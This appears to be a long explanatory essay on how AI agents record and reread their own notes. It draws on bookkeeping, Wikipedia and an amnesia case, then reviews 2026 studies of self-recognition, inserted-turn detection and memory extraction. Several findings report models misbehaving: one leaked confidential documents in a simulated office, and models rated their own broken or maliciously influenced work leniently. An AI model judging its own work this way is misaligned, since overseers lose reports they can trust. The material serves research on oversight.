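If a laboratory's written record is unclear, a researcher may be able to take a sample from the freezer and measure it again. Many of an agent's tasks also leave something to check, such as a file it changed or a program that can be run to see whether it works.

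### Double entry and the bank's statement

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. When the bookkeeper records the payment of invoice 118, she debits the supplier's account by €2,400, because the firm no longer owes the money, and credits the firm's bank account by the same amount. At the end of the month she adds up the debits and the credits separately. If the two totals differ, she has made a mistake.

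If a bookkeeper types €4,200 instead of €2,400 on one side of an entry, the totals differ by €1,800. Swapping two neighbouring digits always produces a difference divisible by nine, so she has a hint about what to look for.

If a bookkeeper invents a payment of *x* euros and enters it on both sides, both totals rise by *x*, so books that balanced before still balance. The same happens if she records a payment in good faith and the bank later rejects it. Leaving out a real payment also keeps the totals equal. When one person makes both entries, she has two chances to notice a writing mistake, but both entries come from the same belief about what happened.

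An agent can get the same limited benefit from double entry, which the harness can enforce with a few lines of code, but balanced books do not confirm that invoice 118 was paid.

Accountants divide the work. One employee approves a payment, another sends it, and a third keeps the books, so at least two of them have to cooperate to hide a false payment. Some banks also make employees take two weeks of leave in a row. The replacement deals with the customers and accounts herself, so she may discover a fraud that needs constant attention to stay hidden. Resetting a language-model agent also brings in a replacement, but the new instance usually begins by reading the old one's notes and may accept them all.

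The accounts agent in the example approves, sends and records its own payments. Its operator chose this arrangement, and could instead require a person to approve each payment or withhold some of the tools. Small firms with a single bookkeeper have the same weakness, so their owners often have bank statements sent directly to them.

The owner can use the bank's statement to reconcile the books, which means matching each entry for the bank account to an entry on the statement. Some differences arise only because the bank has not processed a payment yet. On Wednesday, the firm's books show €2,400 going out for invoice 118 and the bank's statement does not, so the owner lists the payment as outstanding. When it is still missing a week later, she calls and learns that the bank rejected the order. She would have caught an invented payment in the same way.

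Reconciliation works because the bank's records are independent evidence, but it doesn't catch every error. If the agent had sent €2,400 to the wrong supplier, the bank statement would show a matching withdrawal, and an owner who compared only dates and amounts would see nothing wrong. A complaint from the unpaid supplier would expose the mistake. An agent can reconcile as well as a person if it can fetch the statement from the bank. A copy the agent saved is a weaker check because the agent might have edited it.

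### Wikipedia's rule against citing itself

Unlike a bank statement, which comes from a known source, a claim on the web may come from anywhere, including from the person checking it. Wikipedia's policy addresses this by forbidding editors to use one Wikipedia article as a source for another. The ban also covers sites that copy Wikipedia and publications that took the claim from it.

In 2008, an American student edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Newspapers and websites repeated the name, and the article later cited a British newspaper for it. A reader who checked the citation would have found a real newspaper using the name, which would have seemed to be independent support.

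The policy can't stop this by itself, because a journalist who copies from Wikipedia may not say so. An editor has to notice that the name appeared in the Wikipedia article before the newspaper. Editors can check this because Wikipedia keeps a dated history of every edit, and it has many editors who might think to look.

Agents can create such loops faster. Suppose the accounts agent posts a weekly summary on the firm's internal website that lists invoice 118 as paid. A month later, another instance searches the site for confirmation of the payment and finds the summary. It may not be able to tell that an earlier instance wrote it. Even a summary under a colleague's name could be based on the agent's email. The new instance needs to know the source and date of the summary's information, which search results often omit.

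Wikipedia's policy has an exception for articles about Wikipedia itself, where editors may cite its pages with caution. Similarly, the hearsay rule doesn't apply if all that matters is that someone made a statement. The agent's note is good evidence that an instance wrote the sentence "Invoice 118 was paid on Tuesday". This can help someone investigate the mistake, but it doesn't help the supplier.

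### Clive Wearing and his diary

All these safeguards assume that people forget some things and remember others. Clive Wearing, a British conductor, could retain almost nothing new after a herpes infection in March 1985 damaged parts of his brain that are important for memory. In *The Abyss*, Sacks (2007) describes a memory span of only seconds, while Rathbone et al. (2009) put his conscious recollection at no more than a couple of minutes.

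Clive Wearing's wife, Deborah, recalls in Radiolab's *Clive* (2010) that the people around him put a diary by his bed, wrote in it first that he was in St. Mary's Hospital in Paddington, and then encouraged him to write. He checked his watch and recorded, at 2:10 in the afternoon, that he was properly awake. At 2:14 he was "finally awake", and at 2:35 "completely awake". He often crossed out an earlier entry because he was sure he had been unconscious when he supposedly wrote it.

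In an archive recording that Radiolab broadcast, Deborah shows him a line in the diary and asks whether the handwriting is his. He says it is, but insists that he knows nothing about it and has never seen the book. When she asks how the writing got there, he answers, "I did it." The recording is useful because Sacks embellished some of the case histories in an earlier book.

Wearing could therefore recognize that he had written an entry without believing it. Otto, by contrast, believes his notebook as soon as he reads it. Wearing's case also clearly illustrates Barnett's point about diaries, since knowing that he wrote an entry gave him no access to his reasons for writing it. He was wrong to reject the entries, because he had been awake each time. An agent that discarded all its notes would make a similar mistake.

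According to Sacks, other people with amnesia can usually infer from an empty coffee cup, or a page in their own handwriting, that they have been doing something. He suspected that Wearing could not do this because his perceptions vanished before he could think about them. Another patient filled the gaps with confident inventions, and within a few minutes mistook Sacks for a customer in a delicatessen, a kosher butcher and another doctor.

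Wearing could still perceive the present normally. He could look at the clock, the room and the person in front of him without asking anyone for access. An agent can't look at the bank's records without a tool for the bank, and it won't happen to notice something like an empty cup while it is doing something else.

He also kept habits and skills. He could read music, play the organ and conduct his old choir, although a recording of himself conducting astonished him. After years in a new home, he could find the cups and the milk when he made coffee, but he could not say where they were. He began to unfasten his seat belt as the car approached the gate. Sacks also retells how the doctor Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his hand and pricked a patient with severe amnesia when they shook hands. She later refused to shake his hand but could not remember why.

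A language model learns many general skills in training, but while its weights stay fixed, it doesn't form new record-keeping habits from its work. If a rejected payment causes trouble on Tuesday, an instance working on Friday will be no more careful with the word "accepted" unless its context contains a warning.

Most importantly, Wearing had other people. Deborah could tell him what had happened and distract him when he was distressed. The staff at his home counted the monologues in which he compared his life to death and used the number to judge how he was doing, which gave them a record that did not depend on his diary. An agent that runs unattended for a week may have nobody to do these things, though its operator could appoint someone.

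Unlike Wearing, who forgot one entry before he could compare it with the next, an agent can compare hundreds of notes within a single context and follow a long argument about which of them is wrong. It can therefore notice a problem when two notes contradict each other, even if it needs other evidence to settle which is right.

### What each safeguard presupposes

The table marks what each safeguard needs for its usual purpose. An agent lacks something "by nature" if no harness setting could give it to the model itself, and "by default" if a designer or operator could supply it. Once an event has left the context, the agent lacks memory of it by nature, because loading the log only gives the agent more to read. Also missing by nature is a lasting person who answers for the record. A bookkeeper can lose her job or reputation over a false entry years later, but the instance that wrote a note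 may no longer exist a few days later. The firm that runs the agent can still accept responsibility, much as an employer does for a clerk who has left.

| Safeguard | Memory of the event or of making the record | Second observer | Counterparty's record | Physical trace | Lasting person who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed memory (Rule 612) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recorded recollection (Rule 803(5)) | Some, at least of how the witness worked | No | No | No | Yes |
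| Business records (Rule 803(6)) | No | No, but a custodian must know the system | No | No | Yes, usually the firm and its staff |
| Witnessed laboratory notebook | Helpful | Yes | No | Yes, the bound pages and sometimes a sample | Yes |
| Double entry by one person | No | No | No | No | No |
| Separation of duties | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reconciliation with the bank | No | Helpful | Yes | No | Someone must follow up differences |
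| Wikipedia's rule against citing itself | No | Yes, a source that did not copy the claim | No | No, but a dated edit history helps | No |
| **Does an agent lack it?** | **By nature, once the event has left its context** | **By default** | **By default, if it has no access** | **By default, where a trace exists** | **By nature, though its operator can answer for it** |

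## Experiments on whether models recognise and fairly judge their own text

A bookkeeper who has forgotten a payment may still recognise her initials on a note about it and vouch for the note, because she knows how she works. An instance that opens the accounts agent's notes on Friday has no memory of writing "Invoice 118 was paid on Tuesday". It might still recognise the sentence as its own kind of writing, and might then check it less strictly than a stranger's. Researchers have tested both possibilities by asking models who wrote a text and how good it is. The answers depend heavily on where in the conversation the text appears.

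A conversation reaches a model as a list of messages, each with a role. The system message contains the developer's instructions, user messages contain what a person or program has sent, and assistant messages contain the model's own earlier output. The harness builds this list, so it can place any text under any role. An experimenter can therefore keep a text fixed and change only who appears to have written it.

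### Own words and supplied words

Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell what one has perceived from what one has imagined. In one test, participants read some word pairs in full and make up the second word of others. Later they have to say which second words were their own. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard gave this test to six open models from the Gemma and Llama families in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026).

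In the first experiment, each model judged the source of a word immediately after dealing with the pair. All six models correctly identified every word they had generated as their own, which was easy because the word had only just appeared in the context. Accuracy on supplied words varied more, ranging in one version of the test from 48% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 100% for Llama 3.3. Some models wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one, so the question of its source had no good answer.

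In the second experiment, a model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before judging any sources. When models weren't told whether their answers were right, they correctly attributed 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own, crediting the rest of their own words to the user. The two figures average 57%, and a model that always answered "supplied" would average 50%. Much of the difference therefore reflects a tendency to answer "supplied" rather than a good memory for what the user wrote. One version of Gemma 3 misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs, whereas Llama 3.3 could tell the sources apart fairly well.

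Feedback after each answer closed the gap, with both figures at about 57%. It did not help every model, however, and the smallest Gemma began to give systematically reversed answers. In the delayed test, the models' confidence had almost no relation to whether their answers were right.

This kind of mistake is serious for a record keeper. An agent that wrote "paid" itself but later believes the bank supplied the word is treating its own conclusion as evidence. People err in the same direction on word pairs, often believing they saw a word they only imagined.

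The task is a fair model of note-taking because the model had to write out the second word in its reply whether or not the user had supplied it, so it could tell the two cases apart only by going back to the user's message. An agent that copies the bank's status into a note creates the same difficulty. However, the delay consisted only of later turns in the same conversation, without compaction or a reset. The models made these mistakes while the conversation still recorded who had supplied each word, whereas an instance reading the note on Friday usually has less evidence of where its contents came from.

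### Turns that somebody else inserted

In Gertler's story, someone secretly replaces Otto's notebook with an altered copy. Some companies let developers do something similar to a model by writing text into its assistant messages. The model then continues as if it had generated that text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when this has happened.

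To create insertions that were out of character but harmless, they started with 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as tea or coffee, and phrased each in seven ways. For each model, they kept the questions it answered consistently. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. They asked the model whether somebody had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me".

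Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and it never disowned a genuine turn. Wang and colleagues report this as balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of text:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of insertions detected + share of genuine turns accepted)

Opus 4.5 accepted every genuine turn but missed most of the insertions, so it scored 55% to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are a cautious estimate because the model had to answer without reasoning first. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Warning models beforehand that somebody might insert text also helped, but it led them to reject some genuine turns as not their own.

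An agent at work is seldom asked whether it wrote a text. When Wang and colleagues replaced one turn of a conversation and had models continue it, the models almost never mentioned the change, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did so unprompted. A model can also depart from an inserted text without identifying it as inserted. After its reasoning was tampered with, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference almost half the time, but in about half of those cases it still answered "me" when asked who wrote the reasoning.

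Models base these answers partly on style. When a different model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Claude models flagged it much more often. In transcripts of software work, Opus 4.5 distinguished its own turns from another model's fairly well, but it did little better than chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of this apparent skill came from hidden tags that Inspect, the UK AISI's testing software, had accidentally left in GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its answer, and removing them changed the results.

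Some models were also more likely to identify a transcript as their own if the software task in it had succeeded. Wang and colleagues saw this most clearly in GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled nearly all the transcripts of software work as not its own, including most of its own successes. If a model tends to attribute successes to itself, its answers about who wrote an entry in its record are unreliable, because they depend partly on how the work turned out.

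### Why studies of recognition disagree

Some earlier studies reported that models recognise their own text well, and others that they barely beat chance. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, traced much of this disagreement to how researchers had asked the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, chat replies, answers to safety questions and computer code. Models did better when they could compare their own text with another model's than when they judged one text alone, and better when the text appeared in a user message than in their own turn.

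The same experiments showed that models tend to claim whichever text they consider better. A strong model therefore scores well when the alternative comes from a weak one, and can score below chance when it comes from a stronger one. When St. Amand and colleagues asked models to pick the better text instead of their own, the answers closely matched their earlier choices in the paired tests. Most models still beat chance against equally strong rivals, so quality did not fully explain the results. But when a single text appeared in the model's own turn, accuracy against an equally strong rival stayed within five percentage points of chance.

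The note about invoice 118 would be hard to recognise for similar reasons. There is no other text to compare it with, and its six words leave so little room for style that a careful bookkeeper might have written the same sentence.

Results on newer models are also mixed. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compares how well models detect their own output and that of other models from the same generation. On average, the models were no better at detecting their own text, but four of them, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama 3.3, were significantly better at it.

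A model can recognise its own text without remembering that it wrote it. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, calls this "amnesic authorship attribution" because the model relies on statistical regularities in the text rather than recall. Clive Wearing similarly recognised his handwriting but insisted that he had never seen the book. Such recognition can suggest who wrote an entry, but it is not evidence that the entry is true.

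A model may also register the role a text is assigned without registering who wrote it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) compared the same text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. In 13 of 25 open models, internal activity distinguished the assistant message from the other two, although the model had not necessarily written the text. If a harness reloads an old summary as an assistant message, the model's internal activity could therefore distinguish it in the same way, even if a different model wrote it.

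### Familiar text and confidence

A model can react to its own text without anyone asking who wrote it. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over all possible tokens v, and the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy is about 0.33 nats. If each has a probability of 50%, it is about 0.69 nats, and if the model is certain of one token, it is zero.

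G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then measured each model's entropy as it read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the differences were not just due to some models writing more predictable text.

This effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. It was also absent before post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. In one model family for which the researchers had versions from several stages of training, the effect at first appeared only in the assistant's turn and later spread to text in other positions.

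Part of the explanation is surprise. The surprise of a token is S = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave it before it arrived. G. and Lindsey added tokens of varying surprise to a fixed context and measured how far the entropy of the next prediction moved from its old value H. The result was roughly linear:

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

Here a is positive, so a token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain, and an unsurprising one makes it more certain. In the chat format, β was strongly negative, so the entropy fell even when a token was only as surprising as expected. A model reading its own answer finds few tokens surprising and becomes more certain as it goes. Directly adjusting the internal activity that tracks surprise moved the entropy in the same direction.

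The same paper distinguishes this reaction from the ability to report an insertion. Llama 3.1 could often report correctly whether somebody else had started its answer. It did so by comparing the answer with an intention it had stored internally when it read the question, without using the surprise signal. After a reset, the context contains neither the question nor the stored intention. If agents use a similar mechanism, a new instance would lack what it needs to report that someone else wrote a note, but it could still find the wording familiar.

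Low entropy reflects a model's confidence about the next word, not about the world. An instance that reads "paid" and continues with low entropy has not necessarily become more confident that the supplier has the money. G. and Lindsey did not test whether it does, nor did they test agents, whose contexts mix their own text with files and tool results. They found that text the same model wrote under a different persona, such as a pirate, was less familiar to the model than text written under a matching one. Notes from an instance with very different instructions might also be less familiar.

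### Leniency towards one's own actions

Recognising their own text would do little harm if models judged it fairly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by having ten models rate the same action in different positions. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user message in a new context. In the other conditions, the model rated the action after producing it, either in the same turn or in the next one.

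The clearest results come from computer code, because the researchers could run tests to find out which changes worked. Each model proposed a fix for a real software problem and rated how likely it was to be correct. A fair rater doesn't need to give any particular score, but it should give working fixes higher scores than broken ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, measures this. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half:

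AUROC = P(R₊ > R₋) + ½ P(R₊ = R₋)

R₊ is the rating of the working fix and R₋ is the rating of the broken one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give 0.5.

When the models rated fixes in a new context, the AUROC was 0.99, which means they scored a broken fix above a working one in about 1 of every 100 pairs. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (8 in 100) when the model had produced the fix in its previous turn, and to 0.89 (11 in 100) when it produced and rated the fix in the same turn. The models mainly raised their scores for broken fixes, rather than for all fixes.

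In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes sent confidential documents to an outsider. It rated some of these disclosures 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw them in a new context, but 0 when they were its own recent actions. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. In another setting, models were five times more likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction when the code was their own. Letting models reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

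The position of the text and its real author both mattered. The AUROC stayed at 0.99 when another model's code was in the assistant's turn. The leniency appeared mainly when the model had generated the code itself, which suggests it recognised its own work in some way. Computer-use tasks were a partial exception, since ratings there shifted even for actions the rater had not produced.

A fresh context avoids this leniency because the action no longer appears to be something the model has just done. For invoice 118, the harness could show a new instance the note and the bank's reply without saying where they came from. That instance may still not be a good enough reviewer for other reasons.

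A reset should have some of the same benefit. Tuesday's instance has just ordered the payment and written the note, and Khullar and colleagues found models most lenient in that position. Friday's instance reads the note from a file and has taken no action that the note would justify. It may judge the note more fairly than Tuesday's instance would, but its context usually doesn't include the bank's reply.

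### Does a fresh context remove all favouritism?

Outside a running conversation, not all models favour their own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this with a task that removed differences in style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and the same models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. But nearly all the judges liked some models' selections, and some judges were more generous than others. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for both patterns and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores, the average advantage for a model's own selections was 0.003 points.

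Other comparisons show that individual models differ in how harshly they judge their own text. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), which concerns the psychological safety of chatbots, a Gemini model gave answers from its own family an average score of 4.14, while two other judges gave the same answers 3.16. GPT-5 and Claude were slightly harsher on their own answers than the other judges were. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had models audit solutions to science problems. GPT-5.2 was harder on its own solutions than the two other auditors were, finding fault with 35% of them compared with the others' 22%. It also faulted 42% of other models' solutions, which on its own would suggest mild leniency towards its own work.

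An operator therefore can't assume that a model will be either lenient or strict with its own notes in a new context. The operator has to test that particular model and compare its ratings with an outside standard, since a model may rate its own work highly just because the work is good.

### When a label is enough

Harnesses often tell an agent that a file contains its own notes. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, such labels had little effect on how models rated code. Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure code in a fresh context and either said the model had written it, said another model had, or didn't mention who wrote it. A model's average ratings under these conditions were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

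*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect. The researchers had a model write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then had it answer the question without help in a new session. If it answered correctly, they showed it the earlier argument and asked again. They presented the argument either anonymously or as "produced by you in a separate earlier session".

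They measured how often a model gave up its correct answer:

flip rate = P(final answer wrong | first answer right, argument available)

| Model | Flip rate, anonymous argument | Flip rate, argument labelled as the model's own | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
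| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |
| Mean | 48.7% | 55.7% | +7.1 |

The label raised the flip rate of every model, by 7.1 points on average. Without the two small Qwen models, the average would be about 3 points. The argument itself had a far larger effect than the label, since even the model that flipped least changed 17.5% of its correct answers after reading an anonymous argument.

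The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the tasks differ. Khullar and colleagues asked the model to rate code it could inspect line by line, so a sentence about who wrote the code added little. In *Who Flips?*, the model had already given one answer and then read an argument for another, with a label indicating that it had once reasoned its way to that answer too. This gave the model some reason to reconsider, although the label was misleading because the researchers had instructed the model to argue for the wrong option.

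The measures also differ. When a model is close to switching its answers, a small shift in its preference can change many of them. The same shift might move an average rating by a few tenths of a point, which Khullar and colleagues would count as weak.

The work of Chae and colleagues supports this reading. In a second experiment, they labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with the other label, about 7% of the range of the seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges leaned this way, though for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. When they repeated the test with research proposals,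 the overall score moved by about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the feasibility score fell slightly. Differences of that size would fit within the half-point band that Khullar and colleagues observed.

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal and colleagues did not include a condition in which the label named another model, so some of the 7.1 points might come from learning that anyone had already worked on the question. Chae and colleagues did compare the model with another model, but their questions asked for opinions about stories and proposals and had no correct answers.

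The heading that introduces an agent's notes may matter most when a note conflicts with something else, such as the supplier's complaint. If the instance gives extra weight to reasoning labelled as its own, a heading such as "your notes from earlier" could lead it to favour the note. A heading that states which instance or program wrote the file, and from what source, would at least give the instance something to check.

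### Asking a model to audit itself

An operator might try to avoid these problems by asking a model how much of its own text lacks support. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested this in *The Personalization Mirage*. They gave 12 models three facts about an imaginary user and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. Each model then marked the claims in its own answer that the three facts did not support. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12, independently judged whether the same claims were supported. It agreed with a human reader on 95% of a sample of 400 claims.

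This outside judge marked between 35% and 49% of each model's claims as unsupported. It tended to mark the most claims for the models that had marked the fewest of their own. Qwen3 8B marked 13% of its own claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, and the judge marked 49%, the highest. Kimi K2.5 marked 58% of its own claims, and the judge marked 43%.

The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders and +1 the same order. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 12 models, and its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models apply the word "unsupported" more strictly than others, so a low self-reported figure may mean only that a model judges its own text leniently.

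Self-audits were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. If a model found many unsupported claims in one of its answers, the judge usually found an above-average number there too, with AUROC values from 0.58 to 0.83. An operator could let the accounts agent choose which of its notes most need checking, but a clean report would not show that the notes are sound.

The error rate also depended on the wording of the request. When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts, and had them give evidence for each point, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. The tasks partly explain the high rates elsewhere, since nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts without inventing something. Agents required to produce a complete report may invent details for a similar reason.

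### From the next turn to the next week

These experiments cover many models, but the text seldom had to travel far before a model judged it.

| Study | Models | What came between writing and judging |
|---|---|---|
| Ranjan and colleagues | Gemma 3 in two sizes, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 | Later turns of the same conversation |
| Wang and colleagues | Among others Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models | At most later turns of the same conversation |
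| G. and Lindsey | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, DeepSeek 67B, Yi 1.5, OLMo 3 and others | A new context with the same question |
| Khullar and colleagues | Claude 3.5 to 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS, GPT-5 | Nothing, one turn, or a new context |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Qwen3.5 | A new session with the same question |
| Chae and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and six others | A new session with the same list of story elements |
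| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.5 and others | One turn |

The newest models in the table date from April 2026, and later ones may behave differently. The available trends are mixed. G. and Lindsey found that larger models react more strongly to their own text. In *Who Flips?*, the label had less effect on larger Qwen models than on smaller ones, but this pattern did not hold across model families.

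None of these experiments tests how agents normally use notes. An agent writes a note because it expects to need it, the harness stores it, and a later instance gets it back as a file or a tool result. The experiments mostly used user and assistant messages, so they don't show whether a model treats a memory file more like a stranger's text or more like its own turn. Khullar and colleagues did not study long runs or compaction. *Who Flips?* used a new session, but the model had been told to write an argument defending a wrong answer, not to record what it believed. A single judgement also can't show what happens when an agent rereads and rewrites the same note many times.

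The experiments on judgement also gave the model more information than an instance usually has after a reset. The rater could inspect the code, and the self-auditing model still had the three facts about the user. If an instance has only the word "paid" for both invoice 117 and invoice 118 and rates the two notes equally, its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Seeing the bank's two replies could help it score higher, but removing its bias would not.

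For such notes, whether the agent looks for those replies would be a more useful measure than the rating. To test this, researchers could reset an agent, return notes of known accuracy through its usual memory tool under different headings, and count how often the agent checks the bank before answering the supplier.

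## Experiments in which agents reread what they wrote

The self-recognition experiments mostly asked a model to judge one text once, but agents reuse their notes. A model writes the notes from something it has read, a later instance acts on them, and that instance may add its own writing to the same files. Researchers have tested each of these steps, and errors can enter at the first, when the model writes the notes.

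### From a hedged remark to a flat fact

Many memory products have a language model extract the facts from a conversation and save each one as a short sentence, instead of keeping the original remarks. Suppose the accounts agent had said on Tuesday, "The bank accepted the order, so invoice 118 is probably paid." Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested what happens to words like "probably" when a model extracts facts from such remarks.

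When given casual, second-hand remarks about a person's role at work, the products mem0 and LangMem rewrote every remark as a flat statement with a date. A store that saved the conversation word for word kept the original phrasing every time. Kwon tried four models as mem0's extractor, and each removed the hedge from at least four of five phrasings, so the problem is not limited to one model. A third product, Zep, tracks how facts change over time. It never stored a flat claim when the speaker had said "probably", but it did so for 11 of 12 people when the speaker had passed on a rumour.

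Kwon then skipped the store and put a false claim about the person's role directly into the prompt of an agent that approves or refuses requests. Kwon varied only the wording of the claim. The table gives the share of requests that each model wrongly approved.

| Wording of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
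| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat statement, credited to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat statement, falsely credited to an official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% comes from the mix of requests in the test, so its exact size is less informative than the pattern across rows. Naming a source made almost no difference, while "probably" stopped the two Claude models completely and the others in part. "Reportedly" had little or no effect. Kwon read the models' explanations for approving requests despite "reportedly" and found that GPT-4o mini and Llama ignored the word every time. Claude Sonnet pointed out the weak source in 18 of 19 cases but approved the request anyway.

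When a flat note falsely gave the person a lower role, all three models that Kwon tested refused legitimate requests every time, so the models weren't simply inclined to say yes.

A true remark can cause the same trouble once it goes out of date. Kwon wrote conversations in which the person had held the role and later lost it. If the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated the entry and the agent approved nothing it shouldn't have. If the change happened outside the conversation, the old entry stayed, and the agent wrongly approved 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The bank's later rejection of invoice 118 is this kind of change, because it happens outside the conversation, after the agent has written its note.

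Labels were a poor remedy, since an "unverified" tag beside a sentence stated as fact worked on some models and failed on others. Telling the agents to distrust the note stopped nearly all the wrong decisions, but they then referred every request to someone else, even when the note was correct. They made decisions again only when they could also consult a staff directory, and then all three models in that test decided every case correctly. The directory was always right, but a real one might not be.

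Kwon also told the extracting model to preserve the speaker's doubts. This cut wrong approvals from 45% to 10% and left confident statements usable. The instruction would help with "probably paid", but the accounts agent had no doubts to record when it wrote "paid".

Kwon built these scenarios by hand, often with a dozen or fewer distinct cases, so the percentages don't estimate how often real agents make such mistakes.

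### Lessons written after bad luck

Kwon's agents usually had only the note to rely on. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) also gave the agent reading the note the full record, and tested whether a misleading note could still change its decision.

Each of 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, had two interchangeable tools. One had succeeded in 80% to 93% of several hundred past runs, and the other in 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent chose the tool with the better record. Nakayashiki assigned that run either a success or a temporary error, so the outcome was not evidence of how good the choice was. A model wrote a lesson from the run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory method for agents. A new session of the same model then received the record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and chose a tool for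 the next run.

The tasks were designed so that the better tool would still have the better record after failing once more. After a failure, the 11 models chose the worse tool in 0.4% of cases when given an irrelevant memory item, and in 11.6% when given the lesson written from that failure. With a lesson written from a success of the same tool, the rate was again 0.4%.

Nakayashiki's main measure removes any effect that the failure has without the lesson:

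effect = (F_lesson − S_lesson) − (F_neutral − S_neutral)

F is the share of sessions that chose the worse tool after a failure, and S is the share that did so after a success, each measured with either the lesson or the irrelevant item. The result is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points.

The reader already knew about the failure, so the lesson added no new observation. The reader may have counted one piece of bad luck twice, once as a result and once as advice. Nakayashiki's design can't confirm this, because no reader received a memory item that repeated the failure without drawing a lesson from it. The lesson written after a failure did little harm by itself, since its readers chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time when the previous run had succeeded.

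Half of the records included a sentence explaining that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points with that sentence and 18.1 points without it. Without the sentence, a reader could suspect that the tool was still broken, so switching was less clearly a mistake.

The effect also varied widely between models. It was 35.2 points for Qwen 3.8 Max and 27.7 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the four conditions that the formula compares. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its failure lessons, more often than any other model, but one of its lessons described the failure as "expected variance". Each model read only its own lessons, so the results don't show whether careful writing or careful reading kept a model from choosing the worse tool. They also don't show whether leniency towards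 its own text made a model more likely to follow its lessons.

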